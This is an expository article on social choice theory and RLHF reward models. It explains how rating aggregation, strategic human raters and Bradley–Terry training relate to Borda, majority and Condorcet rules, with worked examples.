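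*Majority judgment* is the best-known voting system based on medians. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who introduced it in 2007, replaced numbers with grades in words such as "excellent" and "poor", so that voters would share an understanding of what each grade means. The candidate with the highest median grade wins, and with an even number of voters the lower of the two middle grades counts. To break a tie, the counters remove one copy of the shared median grade from each tied candidate and compare the medians again. For example, a candidate with grades of 5, 4, 2 and another with 4, 4, 3 both have a median of 4. Once a 4 is removed from each, the lower middle grades are 2 and 3, so the second candidate wins.

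Balinski and Laraki dismiss cases like the 98-to-1 result as contrived. Darlington (2018), in *Are Condorcet and Minimax Voting Systems the Best?*, replies that a milder version of the problem is common. A voter who rates both candidates above both medians, or both below, could swap the two ratings without changing either median, so their preference between the two doesn't affect the result. Darlington placed 10,000 simulated voters and many random pairs of candidates in a two-dimensional space of opinions and had voters rate candidates by distance. On average, about 40% of voters were in this position. The share approached 99% when the candidates were especially close together, but the choice between such similar candidates matters least. The 40% figure is more worrying for a reward model, though it depends on a model of elections that may not describe how people rate text.

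### Exaggeration and approval voting

All these calculations assume honest ratings, but a rater who knows how the developer will combine the ratings can gain influence by exaggerating. If one of the 55 raters who prefer A gave it 10 and B 0, A would gain nine points on B. B leads by 305 points in total, so 34 of the 55 could make A win by doing this if everyone else stayed honest. The other 45 already rate the responses eight points apart, so each could add only two points to B's lead. If everyone exaggerated, A would average 5.5 and B 4.5, so A would win, as it would in a majority vote.

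Stretching the ratings doesn't prevent this. The larger group already rates C at 0, and if it also dropped B to 0, A would win by 0.55 to 0.45 even with C on the list.

Darlington tested how few exaggerators it takes to change a result. He put 999 voters on a left–right scale, with candidate A at the centre and candidate B slightly to one side. With honest ratings based on distance, A won the majority vote by 551 to 448 and also had the higher average and median. He then had B's most extreme supporters, one at a time, give B the highest rating and A the lowest rating that any voter had honestly given. B had the higher average after nine voters exaggerated and the higher median after 14 did.

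A's lead, which Darlington calls a landslide, was large only in the number of voters who preferred A. No voter's honest ratings of the two candidates differed by more than 0.26 points, while ratings across all voters spanned about 3.3 points. A's total lead was therefore about 26 points, and each exaggerator removed about three. Averages are easy to manipulate when most raters are nearly indifferent and the scale leaves them plenty of room to exaggerate. The lead in the 100-rater example is much larger relative to the scale, so overturning it takes 34 of the raters.

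Medians usually give fewer people a reason to exaggerate, and Balinski and Laraki defend them on this ground. In the 100-rater example, the 45 raters who prefer B can't change either median by moving their ratings to the ends of the scale. But Darlington's 14-voter example shows that medians offer limited protection against exaggeration when the two options are close.

A rater judging more than two responses also has to decide how to score those in the middle. In *Preference intensity representation*, Nuñez and Laslier (2014) asked whether strategic voters would ever use the middle of a scale. They studied additive rules, which add up each candidate's points across all ballots. They called a ballot *extremal* if it doesn't amount to abstaining and isn't a mixture of other available ballots. On a scale from 0 to 10, a ballot of 10, 5, 0 is an equal mixture of 10, 10, 0 and 10, 0, 0, so it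 is not extremal. Only ballots containing just 0s and 10s can be extremal. Nuñez and Laslier proved that two additive rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if their extremal ballots are the same apart from the size of the points.

One of these rules is *approval voting*, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like, giving each a 1 and the rest a 0, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. In a large election with strategic voters, rating from 0 to 10 is equivalent to approving or disapproving, because each additional point for a candidate has roughly the same tiny chance of changing the result. If one more point helps the voter, the remaining points help too. This argument fails in small electorates, where voters may have no reason to exaggerate. Even there, according to the working paper *Overstating*, offering more grades does little to change who can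 win.

Approval voting can elect the Condorcet winner if voters know enough about each other. Suppose polls show who is first and who is second, and a single vote is most likely to matter in a close race with the leader. A strategic voter should then approve everyone they prefer to the leader, and approve the leader only if they prefer the leader to the runner-up. If all voters do this, every other candidate is approved by exactly the voters who prefer that candidate to the leader. When the Condorcet winner leads the polls, more than half of the voters approve the Condorcet winner and fewer than half approve any rival, so the Condorcet winner is elected, as the polls predicted.

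If the polls put someone other than the Condorcet winner in the lead, more than half the voters approve the Condorcet winner. For the polls to be right, the runner-up in the polls must get at least as many approvals. But then fewer than half the voters prefer the leader to the runner-up, so the leader can't win and the polls are wrong. Polls can therefore be self-confirming only if they put the Condorcet winner first. In the 100-rater example, if polls put B ahead of A, the 55 would approve only A and the 45 only B. A would win 55 to 45 and lead the next poll.

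This result requires a large electorate, a Condorcet winner, reliable polls and strategic voting by nearly everyone. In small electorates, game theorists have found approval-voting equilibria that don't elect a Condorcet winner. Annotators usually have no polls, and if only some of them exaggerate, they gain influence at the expense of those who answer honestly. Range voting also can't deliver both of its advertised benefits at once. In the 100-rater example, B has the greatest total value if honest ratings measure it correctly, but fully strategic raters would choose A.

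Some developers give raters only two values from the start. In *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), experts marked questions about research papers 0 or 1 on effort, use of evidence and grounding in the paper. *IntelliAsk* uses two values to reduce ambiguity and keep annotators consistent. Its reward model predicts the more likely label for each criterion and adds up the three labels. If annotators disagree about a criterion and the model learns their proportions correctly, the more likely label is the one most of them chose, which is also their median. This leaves raters no room to exaggerate on a single criterion. But they can still draw the line between 0 and 1 in different places, and in the 100-rater example, moving that line from 6 to 7 changed the winner.

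### Simulations of manipulated ratings

Durand, Mathieu and Noirie (2012), in *On the Manipulability of Voting Systems*, estimated the financial cost of exaggerated ratings. They simulated 38 network operators voting on the route for a connection, with each operator's honest rating equal to its income or loss from that route. Under range voting, the operators who preferred some other route to the winner could get it chosen in 96% of cases if everyone else stayed honest. These manipulations reduced total income from the best possible level to an average of 37% of that level, and the worst caused an overall loss.

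The same operators did much better under the single transferable vote, which here works like FairVote's ranked choice voting. Honest votes produced 95% of the best possible income. Coalitions could manipulate fewer than 20% of cases, and average income was still 90% after manipulation. With other assumptions about costs and the number of routes, coalitions could still manipulate range voting in more than 85% of cases.

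These figures probably overstate the danger of manipulation for most rating tasks. Durand and colleagues let operators submit any rating up to the customer's entire payment, although each could earn only a share of it, so honest ratings used a small part of the scale. Nobody on the other side responded to the manipulators, either. Newer evidence is scarce. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (Durand, 2026) compared the standard rules for ranked ballots on Netflix and election data, but left out approval voting, range voting and majority judgment.

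### Strategic raters in reward learning

Raters who can only choose between two responses can still exaggerate by choosing the one they prefer more consistently over many comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater whose reward for one response is 1 higher than for another chooses it about 73% of the time. If this rater chose it 98% of the time instead, a developer who fitted separate rewards for each rater would infer a difference of about 4.

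In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied what raters could gain by misreporting their preferences. In their model, each of $k$ raters values a response according to a weighted sum of its features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average value across raters. Each rater may answer as if their weights were different. A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can ever expect to gain by doing this.

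Two recent methods for learning from diverse preferences are provably not strategyproof. Under one of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, a single strategic rater can in the worst case reduce the average value from near its maximum to almost zero by exaggerating a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone. The proof doesn't establish how often annotators try this.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a fully strategyproof method with $k$ raters can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average value, or 1% with 100 raters. Their proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular rater or only ever choose between the same two options. Everyone else may want the opposite of what that rater wants, and the two options may both be nearly worthless. The bound describes the worst possible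 set of preferences. In practice, a method that is occasionally open to manipulation may still be the better choice.

Their own method leaves raters a small incentive to misreport. It estimates feature weights for each rater separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and picks the policy that does best under the most pessimistic weights consistent with the data. They assume that a policy can adjust each feature independently, for example making responses longer without making them more formal. With unlimited data, the best level of a feature depends only on whether its median weight is positive or negative. This amounts to a majority vote on whether people want more or less of it, so raters gain nothing by exaggerating.

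In this idealised setting, the method also can't produce a Condorcet violation. If most raters want more of some feature than a policy provides, that policy would lose a majority vote to one that provides more of it and is otherwise the same. Any Condorcet winner must therefore follow the majority on every feature, as the method does.

The guarantee is much weaker with limited data. The upper bound on the loss in average value includes a term proportional to $k\sqrt{d/n}$, where $k$ is the number of raters, $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons per rater. With 100 raters, $k\sqrt{d/n}$ falls below 1 only when each rater makes more than 10,000 comparisons per feature, though the actual loss may be well below the bound.

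Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the policy approaches the highest possible average value as raters and comparisons are added. This can't hold for two groups like those in the 100-rater example. Suppose a feature distinguishes A from B, and 55 raters give it a weight of 1 in A's favour while 45 give it a weight of 8 in B's favour. The median weight favours A by 1, while the average favours B by 3.05. Recruiting more raters in the same proportions wouldn't change either number, so the method would keep choosing A even though B has the higher average value.

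## Why reward models trained on comparisons follow the Borda count

A reward model trained on comparisons does not always rank options as the majority does, even though a majority contest uses the same information. In the 100-rater example, a reward model fitted to every rater's comparisons of A, B and C ranks B first, as the average ratings did, although 55 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

This happens because the standard training loss orders responses by *Borda score*, the share of comparisons a response wins against the other responses, averaged over raters and opponents. If $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $z$, and there are $m$ responses, then

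$$\text{Borda}(y) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z)$$

This is Borda's eighteenth-century count in different units. Each ballot gives a response one point for every rival it beats, so with three responses the first choice gets two points, the second gets one and the third gets none. Across the 100 raters, A gets 110 points, B gets 145 and C gets 45. Dividing by the 200 comparisons each response takes part in gives Borda scores of 0.55 for A, 0.725 for B and 0.225 for C.

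### From the training loss to the Borda score

For each comparison with winner $y^+$ and loser $y^-$, the *Bradley–Terry loss* is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right) = -\log \sigma\left(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\right)$$

The loss for each comparison is close to zero when the winner's reward is far above the loser's, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when the rewards are in the wrong order. It equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the rater's choice under the Bradley–Terry model, so minimising the total loss finds the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

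To see how this loss pools raters who disagree, suppose that every rater compares every pair and that the model can give each response any reward, whatever it gives the others. Divided by the number of raters, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right)$$

Now raise $r(y)$ slightly and look at one opponent $z$. Write $\sigma$ for $\sigma(r(y) - r(z))$ and $P$ for $P(y \succ z)$. The raters who chose $y$ make the loss fall at a rate of $P(1-\sigma)$, and those who chose $z$ make it rise at a rate of $(1-P)\sigma$. The net change is $(1-P)\sigma - P(1-\sigma) = \sigma - P$. Adding up all opponents gives

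$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial r(y)} = \sum_{z \neq y}\left[\sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right) - P(y \succ z)\right]$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every response, so

$$\sum_{z \neq y} \sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right) = \sum_{z \neq y} P(y \succ z) = (m-1)\,\text{Borda}(y)$$

The fitted model therefore predicts the right overall win rate for each response. It can be wrong about individual pairs, as long as the errors for each response cancel out.

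Finally, adding $\sigma(0) = \tfrac12$ to both sides fills in the missing term $z = y$. The left side is then $f(r(y))$, where $f(t) = \sum_z \sigma(t - r(z))$ is the same function for every response. Each term of $f$ increases with $t$, so $f$ does too. Therefore, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The proof assumes that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. If every rater prefers one response to all the others, raising its reward always lowers the loss, so the reward grows without limit unless the developer stops training or penalises large rewards. In the 100-rater example, every rater prefers B to C, but the rewards stay finite because some raters prefer C to A and others prefer A to B.

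Halpern and colleagues trace the equality between predicted and actual wins to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Ford did so independently. All four assumed that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the result about Borda scores in nearly its present form in 2009, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell restated it for RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023).

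For the 100-rater example, the fitted rewards are about 0 for A, 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C. Only the differences matter, so A's reward can be set to zero. The model's predictions are wrong on every pair:

| | Actual share of raters | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 55% | 37% |
| A over C | 55% | 73% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The errors for A cancel because its predicted win rates, 37% and 73%, average to 55%, its actual win rate. But the model gives B a 63% chance of beating A, when only 45% of raters prefer B. Policy training then amplifies this error. If A and B start out equally likely, the language model ends up producing B about 200 times as often as A at $\beta = 10$.

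If the Bradley–Terry model were true, most raters would prefer $y$ to $z$ exactly when $y$ had the higher reward, so the response with the highest reward would also be the Condorcet winner. A Condorcet violation requires choices that don't fit the model, such as those of the two groups in the example.

### How a third response decides the winner

C can't win, but including it changes whether A or B does. Without C, A's Borda score is 0.55 and B's is 0.45, and A's fitted reward is 0.2 higher than B's.

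C matters because the Borda count effectively measures strength of preference by the number of places between two responses. The 55 raters in the larger group put A one place above B. The other 45 put B two places above A, with C in between, so their 90 points for B outweigh the larger group's 55 for A. In this case the ratings also favor B, since the larger group rates A one point higher than B and the smaller group rates B eight points higher than A.

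Suppose the smaller group lowers its rating of C from 3 to 0, which puts C below A, and everyone's ratings of A and B stay the same. A now wins 77.5% of its comparisons and B still wins 72.5%, so the reward model ranks A first, even though B still has the higher average rating (7.35, against 4.30 for A). On a fixed scale, C can't affect which of A and B has the higher average, provided that raters don't adjust their ratings to the other options they see.

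*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives a smaller example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. If the only options are red and blue, blue wins three to two. With green included, red wins seven comparisons, blue six and green two, so red has the highest Borda score although most people's first choice is blue. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Darlington's defence of letting other options affect the choice applies here too, but green's position is weak evidence of how much the first two people dislike blue, since they might have put green second for reasons unrelated to blue.

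The outcome also depends on how often each kind of response turns up in the sample. Suppose the developer forms each pair by drawing two responses independently, and a fraction $c$ of the draws are C. The theorem still holds if the Borda score is the chance of beating a randomly drawn opponent, with a response counting as half a win against itself. A's score minus B's is then

$$0.05 - 0.5c$$

The reward model ranks A first if C makes up less than 10% of the draws, and B first if it makes up more. How often A and B are drawn makes no difference.

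Drawing both responses independently matters too, because it gives every response the same mix of opponents. If the developer compares A only with B, and C only with B, minimizing the loss puts A's reward 0.2 above B's. Yet when the two pairs are equally common, B wins 72.5% of its comparisons and A wins 55%, because only B gets easy wins over C. The function $f$ in the proof then differs between responses, so the order of the rewards need not follow the win rates.

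### What the Borda count guarantees

The Borda count never ranks a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first. Every comparison has one winner and one loser, so the average Borda score across all responses is one half. More than half the raters prefer a Condorcet winner to any given opponent, so its score is above one half and some other response must score below one half. By the same reasoning, a Condorcet loser scores below one half and some other response must score above it. The mean-rating rule can rank a Condorcet winner last or a Condorcet loser first.

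The Borda count also respects unanimity. If every rater ranks $y$ above $z$, any rater who prefers $z$ to a third response also prefers $y$ to that response. So $y$ does at least as well as $z$ against every other response, and it wins every direct comparison with $z$.

The Borda count can overrule a majority smaller than $(m-1)/m$ of the raters, but not a larger one. Each rater in effect scores the $m$ responses from 0 to $m-1$, using each number once, so the earlier limit of $W/(W+1)$ for a rating scale of width $W$ applies with $W = m-1$. The limit is two thirds with three responses and 90% with ten. For example, suppose 89 of 100 raters rank A first and B second of ten responses, while the other 11 rank B first and A last. A gets 89 × 9 = 801 points and B gets 89 × 8 + 11 × 9 = 811, so B wins even though 89% of raters prefer A to every other response.

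Drawing more responses per prompt makes larger violations possible. With two responses, the limit is 50%, so the Borda count agrees with majority rule.

Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. B is broadly acceptable in the sense that no rater puts it last. They also report the usual criticism that such a rule can favour bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. In the ten-response example, though, the Borda count goes against the preference of nearly nine in ten raters, which is much more than a narrow majority.

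### Near-duplicate responses

The Borda count depends on which opponents are on the list, so it also depends on how many versions of each answer the list contains. Suppose a language model writes ten versions of A, ten of B and one of C, and raters split evenly between versions of the same answer. C makes up 1/21 of the list, or about 5%, so the versions of A rank highest. If the language model then writes two more versions of C and the raters' opinions stay the same, C's share rises to 3/23, or 13%, and the versions of B rank highest.

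Halpern and colleagues argue that this problem is especially natural for language models, which often give the same answer with different wording, order or length. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but near-copies are harder to detect.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, made this precise using a measure of distance between responses. They require that adding a response very close to an existing one barely changes the rewards of the existing responses, and that the two similar responses get nearly equal rewards. They proved that standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet this requirement.

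To pass it, they reweight the loss. Imagine choosing a point at random from the space of all possible responses and finding the nearest response on the list. The weight $w(y)$ is the chance that this nearest response is $y$, so a response in a crowded region gets a small weight. In Halpern and colleagues' statement of the result, the loss is

$$-\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log\sigma\left(r(y) - r(z)\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

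The second term penalises large rewards, which keeps them finite. Repeating the earlier proof with this loss shows that the rewards that minimise it rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which wins over responses in sparse regions count for more. If raters' preferences change gradually as responses change, the new loss meets the requirement. Procaccia and colleagues also compared the two losses using neural networks, and near-duplicates affected the standard loss significantly more than the new one.

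With this loss, extra versions of C split C's weight, so the number of versions has little effect, but C's total weight still decides the winner. In the example, B wins if C's region covers more than 10% of the space of responses, and A wins if it covers less. The developer sets the size of that region by choosing how to measure distance between responses and where the space ends. Reweighting makes the result more stable, but it doesn't make the loss follow the majority. It doesn't recover strength of preference either. Procaccia and colleagues prove that for any RLHF algorithm, some population has average rewards arbitrarily far from the algorithm's output.

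### When responses share parameters

So far the reward model could give each response any number. A real reward model computes all its rewards from one set of parameters, which lets it score responses that nobody has judged. Changing the reward of one response therefore changes the rewards of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case. Each response has a fixed list of $d$ features, such as a pretrained language model's internal representation of it, and its reward is a weighted sum of them:

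$$r_\theta(y) = \theta_1 x_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d x_d(y)$$

Training chooses the weights $\theta$. Each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum of the same features, with weights of their own.

A linear reward model can't always produce every ranking. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) gives the example of three responses with a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks the responses from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight reverses that order. The model can therefore produce only two of the six possible rankings, neither of which puts the middle response first.

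Ge and colleagues tested this kind of model against two requirements. The first is unanimity, which they call Pareto optimality, and it means that if every rater prefers $y$ to $z$, then $y$ must get the higher reward. The second is *pairwise majority consistency*, which means that if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and some choice of weights can produce that ranking, then the reward model must produce it. The second requirement extends Condorcet's idea from the winner to the whole ranking. It doesn't apply when majority preferences form a cycle, even if there is a Condorcet winner outside the cycle.

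In the 100-rater example, the ranking that agrees with every majority is A, B, C. Bradley–Terry training with free rewards gives B, A, C, so it fails pairwise majority consistency. But it always respects unanimity, because the Borda count does.

Ge and colleagues proved that linear reward models can fail both requirements, even when every rater ranks every response. The result covers the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses. Their proof uses six responses, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, point out that four are enough. Here is a version with numbers, in which 60 raters weight the two features by (1, 3) and 40 raters weight them by (−1, 0):

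| Response | Features | Value to 60 raters | Value to 40 raters | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.50 |
| b | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.32 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All 100 raters prefer c′ to c, but Bradley–Terry training gives the features weights of about 0.19 and 0.13, which puts c′ slightly below c. The ranking also breaks pairwise majority consistency, since the 60 raters' own ranking agrees with every majority and a linear reward can produce it. (In the published proof, the majority's weights are (1, 1), under which those raters would actually prefer c to c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that correcting it saves the result.)

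The reversal in this example is a reward difference of only 0.001, which has almost no effect on later training. If c′ is ten times as far from c, at (−0.1, 0.05), the reward model puts the two in the right order. The theorem shows that the guarantee no longer holds, but it doesn't show that violations are common or large.

### Why a unanimous preference can lose

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the failure with a single rater. Suppose the weight vector $\theta$ must have length 1, and a rater with weights (0.5, 1) compares three responses with features a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.01, 0.01). The rater prefers a to c and c to b. Because a is far from both b and c, the loss on each comparison involving a is lowest when nearly all the weight is on the first feature. But b and c are so close that the loss on their comparison is about $\log 2$ whatever the weights are. Training therefore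 puts nearly all the weight on the first feature and ranks b above c, although the rater prefers c.

This couldn't happen without the limit on length, because scaling up the rater's own weights would bring the loss on every comparison towards zero. Disagreement between raters creates a similar limit. When some raters prefer $y$ to $z$ and others prefer $z$ to $y$, a large score gap in either direction gives a high loss on the comparisons that disagree with it, so the weights can't grow freely. Within that limit, common comparisons and those between very different responses have the most influence on the direction of the weights. A unanimous comparison between similar responses has little influence, and the model can rank those responses in the wrong order.

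With enough features, a linear reward model follows the Borda count again. For example, three responses that don't lie on a line in two dimensions can take any rewards relative to each other, so the Borda theorem applies. More generally, $d$ features are enough for $d+1$ responses unless their feature vectors lie in a common hyperplane. An embedding with thousands of features could easily handle the few responses to one prompt, but the same weights have to score the responses to every prompt in the dataset, and these usually far outnumber the features.

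Making the reward model more flexible does not necessarily restore unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity and pairwise majority consistency can fail together for polynomials of any fixed degree, even with only two features and three raters. Unanimity can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two, if their parameters stay within a suitable finite bound. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same holds for deeper networks and for transformers of a fixed size.

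Each of these proofs starts with a fixed model and then constructs responses on which it fails. For a polynomial of degree $k$, the construction uses $k(k+1)+2$ responses, which is four at degree 1 and 112 at degree 10. A developer instead starts with a dataset and chooses a model. A sufficiently flexible model could fit that dataset as well as free rewards would, so we can infer little from these results about how often large reward models misorder unanimous pairs.

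Even a perfectly flexible reward model would produce the Borda order rather than the majority order, and it could not reproduce a majority cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into the part caused by treating different responses as identical and the part caused by forcing inconsistent preferences onto a single scale. Suppose three responses form a majority cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer the winner of each pairwise comparison. A representation that can't tell two of the responses apart must give them equal rewards. One that distinguishes all three still can't match the cycle, because the reward differences around it must add up to zero, while matching the observed shares would require a difference of $\log 2$ at each step.

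From this, Dong and colleagues argue that richer representations can hurt as well as help. In their experiments on synthetic data and three real datasets, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of features. But if a richer representation keeps all the information in a simpler one, the lowest achievable loss on the full preferences can't rise, because a reward model doesn't have to use the extra detail. Their theoretical bound applies to a restricted set of rewards that changes with the representation. A richer representation reveals more cycles, but that alone doesn't make it worse.

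### Choosing which pairs to compare

Hollender and Kraiczy also asked whether better data could restore unanimity. With a linear reward, a comparison depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, which has a direction and a length. If these differences cover all directions evenly and have the same length, and at least two raters have different weights, then a linear reward trained with the Bradley–Terry loss respects unanimity, even on pairs outside the training data.

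With data this even, rotating $\theta$ towards a rater's own weights without changing its length always lowers that rater's share of the loss. If $\theta$ gets a unanimous pair wrong, some rotation brings it closer to every rater's weights at once. Every rater's loss then falls, so the original $\theta$ can't have minimized the total loss. This argument fails in the four-response example because the data cover only a few directions, and the differences are much longer in some directions than in others.

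A developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Equal lengths are also necessary in general. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example in which the directions are evenly spread but the lengths are unequal, and unanimity fails. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the data or collecting more. The proof also assumes a continuous spread of directions, which no finite dataset has.

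Pairwise majority consistency can fail even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. If a fraction $p$ of raters have one set of weights and the rest have another, consistency requires the reward to follow only the first group when $p$ is just above one half and only the second when it is just below. They suggest that a compromise between the groups would be better in many applications. Their objection is reasonable when the reward can vary continuously, but it amounts to rejecting majority rule for two groups. Someone who thinks the majority should decide in the 100-rater example would accept the sudden switch at 50%.

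### Building the requirements into the reward

Another approach is to enforce the requirements directly. Ge and colleagues found that replacing each pair's votes with the majority's verdict restores pairwise majority consistency, but that no linear rule based on majority verdicts alone can guarantee that unanimous preferences are respected. Their rule therefore also uses the list of unanimous pairs. It gives each response a *Copeland score*, the number of other responses it beats by majority, and then fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the responses that some linear reward could place there without breaking a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the highest Copeland score. This rule satisfies both requirements, and it ranks a response first whenever a majority of raters do.

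The rule relies on the assumption that every rater's ranking comes from a weighted sum of the features. If that is false, there may be no linear reward that matches the raters on every pair they agree about, in which case the rule can't even choose what to rank first.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop this assumption. They add a separate correction $\varepsilon_y$ to each response's linear reward,

$$r(y) = \theta_1 x_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d x_d(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

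and look for the smallest total correction, $\sum_y |\varepsilon_y|$, that satisfies the requirements. The preferred response in each unanimous or majority pair must lead by at least a margin $\eta$, and each weight must lie between −1 and 1. If majority preferences form cycles, they first drop enough majority pairs to break them, while keeping all the unanimous ones. A Condorcet winner still comes first, because it never loses a majority contest and so can't be part of a cycle.

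A solution always exists because the corrections alone can provide one. With every weight set to zero, a developer could use corrections to space the $m$ responses $\eta$ apart, leaving a middle response uncorrected. The total correction is then $\eta \lfloor m^2/4 \rfloor$, so the smallest possible total is never larger than this. In some cases, the features can reduce this total by at most half.

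The total is meant to measure how far the raters' preferences are from anything a linear reward can express, but it can be positive even when a linear reward ranks every required pair correctly. This happens when the linear reward can satisfy every requirement only by a small margin and the developer demands a larger one.

The corrections also apply only to responses in the dataset, so for a new response the developer has just the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that also penalises the linear part whenever it falls short of the margin on a required pair. They tested both on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups deliberate, in which five people ranked four AI-written statements on each question. Each run used 500 questions, 2,000 statements and 768 features per statement. They discarded the corrections and counted how many required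 pairs the linear part put in the wrong order:

| Method | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs | All required pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With penalty on the linear part | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

The 2.24% figure suggests that failures of unanimity also occur outside contrived examples, because a Bradley–Terry model with free rewards would have ranked all of those pairs correctly. The 22.71% figure is harder to interpret because the experiment doesn't separate two kinds of error. Some of those errors come from the limits of a linear reward, but others may be on pairs that the Borda count itself ranks against the majority.

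The comparison also favours the new methods because their programs directly optimise the quantity in the table, and the figures cover the same pairs used for fitting. With 768 features for 2,000 statements, a linear reward has considerable room to fit preferences that won't carry over to new statements. A test on statements left out of the fitting would show whether the advantage holds for new responses, which a reward model has to score during training.

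## Rules that always choose the Condorcet winner, and what they give up

A rule is *Condorcet-consistent* if it picks the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. In the 100-rater example, every such rule picks A, because A beats both B and C by 55 to 45. These rules can disagree only when there is no Condorcet winner, so comparing them requires an example with a majority cycle.

### Five ways to settle a cycle

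When three responses form a cycle, most of the rules below overrule the narrowest majority and agree on the winner. Four responses are enough to separate them. Suppose 15 raters rank responses D, E, F and G as follows:

| Raters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 | D, G, E, F |
| 3 | D, G, F, E |
| 5 | G, E, F, D |
| 4 | E, F, D, G |

The *margin* of a contest is the number of raters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. For example, D beats G by 10 to 5, a margin of 5. The next table also gives margins for a different group of 100 raters, which has the same winner in every contest but different margins.

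| Contest | Margin, 15 raters | Margin, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| D beats G | 5 | 20 |
| E beats D | 3 | 18 |
| F beats D | 3 | 16 |
| G beats E | 7 | 14 |
| G beats F | 7 | 12 |
| E beats F | 9 | 10 |

(Ordinary rankings can produce the second set of margins. If ten raters rank D, G, E, F and ten rank F, E, D, G, they favour D over G by 20 and cancel out on every other pair. Similar groups for all six contests use 90 raters, and the last ten can cancel each other out.)

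*Copeland's rule* counts majority wins. E and G win two contests each, and D and F win one each, so E and G tie for first. The rule does not use margins and gives the same tie in both groups.

*Minimax* picks the response whose worst defeat is smallest. Among the 15 raters, that is D, which never loses by more than 3, while the worst defeats of G, E and F are 5, 7 and 9. Among the 100 raters, it is F, whose worst defeat is 12.

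*Ranked pairs* goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest, accepting each result unless it contradicts those already accepted. With the 15 raters, it accepts E over F, G over E, G over F and D over G, which gives the order D, G, E, F. D's two narrow defeats contradict this order, so the rule drops them. With the 100 raters, it starts by accepting D over G, E over D and F over D, then rejects both of G's wins and ranks E first.

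The *Schulze method* compares chains of pairwise wins. A chain is as strong as its smallest margin, and one response ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. Among the 15 raters, D loses to E by 3, but D beats G by 5 and G beats E by 7, which gives D a chain to E of strength 5. E's strongest chain to D is its direct win, with strength 3, so D ranks above E. D also ranks above F and G, so it wins.

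*Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual judgments. The 15 raters each judge six pairs, making 90 judgments. The ranking G, E, F, D agrees with 57 of them and D, G, E, F with 56, so G wins by one judgment. Checking every ranking is easy for four responses, but the number of rankings grows very quickly with the number of responses, and nobody knows a fast method that always works for long lists.

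| Rule | Winner, 15 raters | Winner, 100 raters |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | E and G tie | E and G tie |
| Minimax | D | F |
| Ranked pairs | D | E |
| Schulze | D | F |
| Kemeny | G | G |

With these 100 raters, every response except D is the sole winner under some rule. Each rule has to overrule some majority, and different rules overrule different ones. How much this matters to a developer depends on how common cycles are.

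Minimax can pick the Condorcet loser, a weakness the other four rules avoid. Suppose three equal groups of raters put three responses in a cycle, so that each response wins one contest and loses another by 67% to 33%. In every group, 45% of raters put a fourth response first and the rest put it last. The fourth response loses every contest, but only by 55% to 45%, so it has the smallest worst defeat and minimax chooses it.

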